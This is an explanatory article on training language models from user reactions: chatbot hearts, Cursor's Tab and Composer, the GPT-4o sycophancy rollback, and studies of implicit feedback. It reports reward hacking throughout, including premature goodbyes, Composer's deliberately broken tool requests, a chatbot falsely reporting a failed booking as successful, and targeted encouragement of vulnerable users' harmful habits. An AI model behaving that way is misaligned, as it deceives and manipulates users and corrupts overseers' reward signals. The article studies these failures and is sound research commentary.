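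The last column of the table shows how the chatbot learned to game the reward. People often leave a heart as they end a conversation, and in the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as others to have one. Both versions trained on hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline. At the higher weight, the chatbot sometimes said goodbye repeatedly while the user was still typing. The number of hearts went up, so Han and colleagues couldn't detect the problem from that count. They found it by reading conversations and counting words.

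Han and colleagues also found that the predictor was poor at telling factual answers from false ones. Training on it mostly made the chatbot more cheerful, and the largest gains in hearts came in role-play, relationship support and companionship. They suggest rewarding predicted hearts only when the helpfulness model rates the answer highly, so that a badly timed goodbye would get no reward.

### Accepted and rejected code

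Cursor, a company that makes a code editor, retrains one of its models on users' behaviour several times a day. The Tab model predicts a programmer's next edit and handles over 400 million requests daily. A user accepts a suggestion by pressing the Tab key. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, the company's own account, give a simplified version of the reward: 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. If the user accepts with probability p, showing the suggestion earns on average

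0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

The model therefore does best by making a suggestion only when the chance of acceptance is above 25%.

Cursor uses the reward directly in a policy-gradient update instead of training a separate model to predict acceptance. This update requires suggestions from the current version of the model, so each new version makes the old data less useful. Cursor therefore releases a new version to users, collects their reactions and trains again, in a cycle of 1.5 to 2 hours.

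The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. If the number of requests stayed the same, users accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01), so nearly all the benefit came from showing fewer unwanted suggestions.

The company later applied the approach to Composer, a model that carries out longer programming tasks. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that each cycle takes about five hours, including automatic tests for regressions before release. In live trials, the model's edits stayed in users' code 2.28% more often, and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied messages.

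Composer also learned to exploit flaws in its reward. Cursor had been discarding any example in which the model made an invalid request to a tool, such as a malformed command to read a file. Because discarded examples carried no penalty, Composer learned to make broken requests on tasks it would probably fail. A similar incentive, zero reward instead of a possible penalty, teaches Tab to hold back doubtful suggestions. Cursor fixed the problem in Composer by counting broken requests as failures. Composer also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits. Cursor noticed this when the edit rate fell, and changed the reward to correct it.

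The Cursor team argues that live training makes such tricks easier to catch, because users want to finish their work and will complain. That is plausible for code, which often fails visibly. Complaints give less protection against behaviour that users enjoy.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, because the updated model was sycophantic: it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

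OpenAI trains its models on several rewards at once, including ones for correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the answers. The April update added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data, along with changes to better incorporate memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. The company's early assessment was that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

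Changes that are harmless separately can together make training favour flattery. Suppose the primary reward gives a frank answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6. Adding a new reward that favours the flattering answer by 0.12 leaves the frank one ahead by 0.08. A second change with the same effect puts the flattering answer ahead by 0.04, although the primary reward is unchanged.

Before release, the update did well in OpenAI's offline tests, and the small group of users in its trial liked it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and decided to trust the positive results. The user trial had measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns. A model that had learned to win approval would probably do well on those measures, so the trial was a poor check on the new reward.

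The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday OpenAI had concluded that the model was misbehaving, and it changed the model's standing instructions that night as a stopgap. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI said in its first account of the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. It later added tests for sycophancy to its release process, and promised to give more weight to hands-on testing and to let behaviour problems block a release even when user trials look good. Neither report compares the update with a version that lacked the thumbs reward, so it is unclear how much of the sycophancy came from that reward.

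### Why flattery earns good ratings

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports evidence that people reward flattery, from three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two of them, participants imagined being someone in a dispute whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong, then read a reply that either endorsed or criticised their actions. In the third, 800 people spent eight rounds discussing a real conflict from their own lives with a sycophantic or a non-sycophantic chatbot.

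People rated the sycophantic replies about 9–15% higher in quality. In the two experiments that used only AI replies, they also said they were about 13% more likely to come back with similar questions. But the sycophantic replies made people more convinced they had been right, by 25% in the live conversations and up to 62% in the imagined disputes. They also made people less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship, by 10% in the live conversations and up to 28% in the imagined disputes. A warmer or more neutral writing style didn't significantly change either effect, so making a chatbot sound less friendly is unlikely to solve the problem.

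These results also complicate OpenAI's plan to emphasise long-term satisfaction. If the company measured satisfaction by whether people return, it could reward the same flattery. Meta chose hearts partly because they correlated with retention, so its signal has the same weakness.

The experiments compared clear endorsement with clear disapproval and didn't include a neutral reply. They also measured ratings and intentions after one conversation, not thumbs-up or thumbs-down feedback or actual visits. Even so, they show that people can prefer an answer that leaves them with a worse understanding of their own situation, so a reward model that predicted those ratings perfectly would still score the wrong answer higher.

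### Two users in a hundred

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) simulated continued training on such approval in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. A language model played the users and gave positive or negative feedback. The researchers trained a chatbot on this feedback with KTO, the method for single approvals and disapprovals, then repeated the process with feedback on each new version. They chose four situations in which they expected trouble, including conversations about personal problems and requests to book a trip.

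The chatbot had already been through safety training and at first behaved almost entirely well, but it learned harmful behaviour within a few rounds. In the booking task, the booking tool failed. The user couldn't see the error and tended to give negative feedback when told about it, so the chatbot learned to say that the booking had succeeded, or to talk the user out of the trip.

In the conversations about personal problems, the researchers made only some users vulnerable. These users approved when the chatbot encouraged a harmful habit, while the rest preferred sound advice. Even when just 2% were vulnerable, the chatbot learned to recognise them from their descriptions and encourage the habit, while still giving everyone else appropriate advice.

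The incentive is easy to see in a simplified case where each group always approves of what it prefers:

| What the chatbot does | Share of users who approve |
|---|---|
| Gives everyone sound advice | 98% |
| Encourages everyone's harmful habits | 2% |
| Adapts to each group | 100% |

Only the chatbot that singles out vulnerable users gets the highest score. In a live trial, it would look like a slight improvement. A random sample of 20 conversations would have about a two-in-three chance of including no vulnerable users.

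Public benchmarks for sycophancy and toxicity also missed the problem. With 2% of users vulnerable, the chatbot scored about the same after training as before. Mixing safety data into the training data, up to 75% of the total, did little to stop the harmful behaviour but improved the benchmark scores. The researchers also had another language model remove harmful conversations from the training data. This often helped, but in the booking task it merely replaced lies with subtler attempts to discourage the user from booking.

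The simulated feedback was deliberately easy to exploit, so these experiments can't show how common such manipulation would be with real people. They do show that the harm can occur even when most users don't give bad feedback. Williams and colleagues point out that paid annotators are harder to target individually than users, because the model usually has no information about who will judge its answers. Users, by contrast, reveal a great deal about themselves in conversation.

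### Who reacts, and to what

Unlike random slips, the errors described so far depend on the answer and on the person, so they don't average out however much data the company collects. Part of the problem is who reacts. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment*, treat a reaction such as copying an answer as the product of two things:

observed reaction = satisfaction × decision to act

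Each factor is 0 or 1, so a copy shows that the user was satisfied, but its absence may mean only that the user had no reason to copy anything. Suppose people use a chatbot for factual questions and for casual conversation:

| | Factual questions | Casual conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Users who are satisfied | 80% | 90% |
| Satisfied users who copy the answer | 50% | 5% |
| Answers copied | 40% | 4.5% |
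| Satisfied users among those who don't copy | 67% | 90% |

A model trained to predict copying would score factual answers about nine times as high as casual ones, even though users are happier with the casual ones. More logs would make this estimate more precise without correcting it. A chatbot trained on these scores might answer a casual remark with a list of facts.

Wang and colleagues correct for this by training one estimator to predict whether a user is satisfied and another to predict whether the user will act. Using the numbers for factual questions, an uncopied answer would count as a good example with a weight of 67% and as a bad one with a weight of 33%. The program updates both estimators, recalculates these weights and repeats, much as expectation-maximisation does with labels and teachers. The method learned accurate reward models from three public datasets with known ratings,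 though the researchers simulated which users would react.

The guarantee for this correction assumes that the program has estimated the shares correctly, which copying alone can't ensure. A copying rate of 40% fits 80% satisfaction and 50% willingness to act just as well as 50% satisfaction and 80% willingness. The company needs other information to tell which is right, such as answers from a sample of users it asks directly.

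Users also can't always judge the responses they rate. People who ask a question because they don't know the answer may not notice a mistake, and they can't penalise a failed booking they haven't discovered. Feedback also arrives long before the consequences of bad advice. A person might give encouragement a thumbs-up and regret following it a month later, when the approval is already in the training data.

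The model also changes who gives feedback in future. Suppose 90% of the users who enjoy flattery return each week, compared with 80% of everyone else. If the groups start at equal size, those who enjoy flattery will make up about 76% of the remaining users after ten weeks. Training on the remaining users' reactions would push the model further towards flattery, even if no individual's taste had changed. The model's behaviour can also reduce the feedback that would reveal its faults. A chatbot that says goodbye early gives people fewer chances to object, and a coding model that avoids edits produces fewer edits to judge.

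Some users give misleading feedback on purpose. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025), a study of real chat logs, includes an example of a user praising an answer that broke the model's safety rules. When ordinary users leave a heart on one message in a thousand, someone who leaves one on every message has a thousand times the usual influence per message. A company can limit how much any one account contributes and keep a separate safety reward that users can't affect. Methods that estimate each user's reliability could also help, provided that honest users outnumber those who coordinate misleading feedback.

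### Learning from what users write

A thumbs-down gives no reason, but many dissatisfied users explain the problem in their next message. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, tested how much these explanations help. They planted errors in good answers, for instance by swapping cause and effect, and had language models revise the answers with or without simulated feedback. They then repeated the test with real complaints from chat logs. The figures show how often the revision fixed the problem:

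| | Without feedback | With feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Larger model, planted errors | 86.3% | 95.6% |
| Smaller model, planted errors | 42.7% | 77.9% |
| Larger model, real complaints | 70% | 89% |
| Smaller model, real complaints | 26% | 53% |

The evidence from planted errors is stronger than the evidence from real complaints because the right answer was known. For real complaints, a language model judged whether each revision addressed what the user had said, which favours revisions written with access to that message. Its judgments also agreed only weakly with those of human annotators.

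Language models often failed to recognise the improvement when they compared the revisions directly. In real conversations where only the revision with feedback had fixed the problem, the judge preferred that revision 34% of the time for the larger model and 54% for the smaller one. This may help explain why *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* reported mixed results from training on users' complaints. However, only about 48% of the real complaints contained anything that should apply to other users. For example, someone who asks for a pasta recipe and then says it should be vegan hasn't found a fault in the original answer.

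Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, turn follow-up messages into training without converting them to a score. Their program shows the model the same conversation again, this time with the user's next message included, and recalculates the probability of every token in the original answer. Each token then gets an advantage:

A = ln [ probability with the follow-up / probability without it ]

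Suppose a user asks for "YES or NO", the model replies "YES, water is wet", and the user complains that they wanted only one word. If seeing the complaint lowers the model's probability for the comma from 0.6 to 0.03, the comma's advantage is ln(0.03/0.6), or about −3. If it raises the probability of "YES" from 0.7 to 0.9, that token's advantage is about +0.25. The update makes the model more likely to say "YES" and less likely to continue after it. COACH also treats feedback as an advantage, but here the model assigns credit to each token based on how the complaint changes its own token probabilities. An unrelated follow-up barely changes these probabilities, so it has almost no effect on training.

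The researchers trained four small models on 14,000 real conversations that others had selected for signs of feedback. Qwen3-8B improved on all five main benchmarks, for example from 49.3% to 51.9% on AlpacaEval, a test of general helpfulness, and from 83.9% to 85.0% on following instructions. The smaller Qwen3-4B rose from 37.9% to 46.1% on AlpacaEval but lost 1.2 points on hard mathematics and programming questions. Training Qwen3-4B to copy the answers in the same conversations lowered its AlpacaEval score to 18.9%, so the gains came from the follow-up messages rather than the answers.

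The method can also adapt a model to one person. With a simulated user who wanted short, casual answers, the trained model beat its original version in over 85% of comparisons after 50 interactions. When the researchers reversed another simulated user's preferences, the model soon reversed its behaviour too. Such fast adaptation is also risky. If a user objects whenever the model disagrees, the model will probably be more likely to agree after seeing the objection, and the update will reinforce that agreement. Kleine Buening and colleagues acknowledge that the method can't distinguish honest feedback from attempts to steer the model towards unsafe behaviour.

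A related method gathers lessons from many interactions before it changes the model. In *Online Experiential Learning for Language Models*, Dong, Ye and colleagues (2026) have a model write notes on what it learned from records of its own attempts at a task. They then train it to respond without the notes as it would with them, and use the improved model to collect new records. On two text-based puzzle games whose rules the models had to discover, success rates rose over successive rounds, and notes worked better than raw records. The games' feedback on whether each move succeeded is accurate, so these tests don't show how the method would handle users who are mistaken or easily flattered.

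### Learning from what users keep

Code gives a company another source of information, because users usually fix a bad suggestion themselves. In *Echo*, Dong, Liang and colleagues (2026) trained a code-completion model at Tencent on the code that remained after users finished editing. When the model makes a suggestion, the program records the text on either side of the cursor. Once the user has moved on, the program treats whatever is now between those two pieces of text as the right answer. A larger language model trims this to a sensible length for a suggestion, and further checks remove faulty code, passwords and personal data.

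The model learns by imitating the resulting correction, without a reward. The researchers also included examples where the right response was to suggest nothing, about one for every ten that contained code. With more of these, the model became too reluctant to make suggestions.

Over five months of improvements to this process, the share of suggestions that Tencent Cloud's own programmers accepted rose from 25.7% to 35.7%. Changes in their projects could account for part of the rise, since the figures come from different months. Users outside the company accepted 25.0% of suggestions from a conventionally trained model and 37.6% from the new one.

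Users don't always keep the code they would consider best. The researchers note that the final code may be a quick workaround, which the model would then learn to suggest to others. The model may also have written that code itself. By the end of the five months, it was generating 38.3% of the code its users produced, so a mediocre suggestion that a busy programmer accepts without editing can become a training example for the next version.
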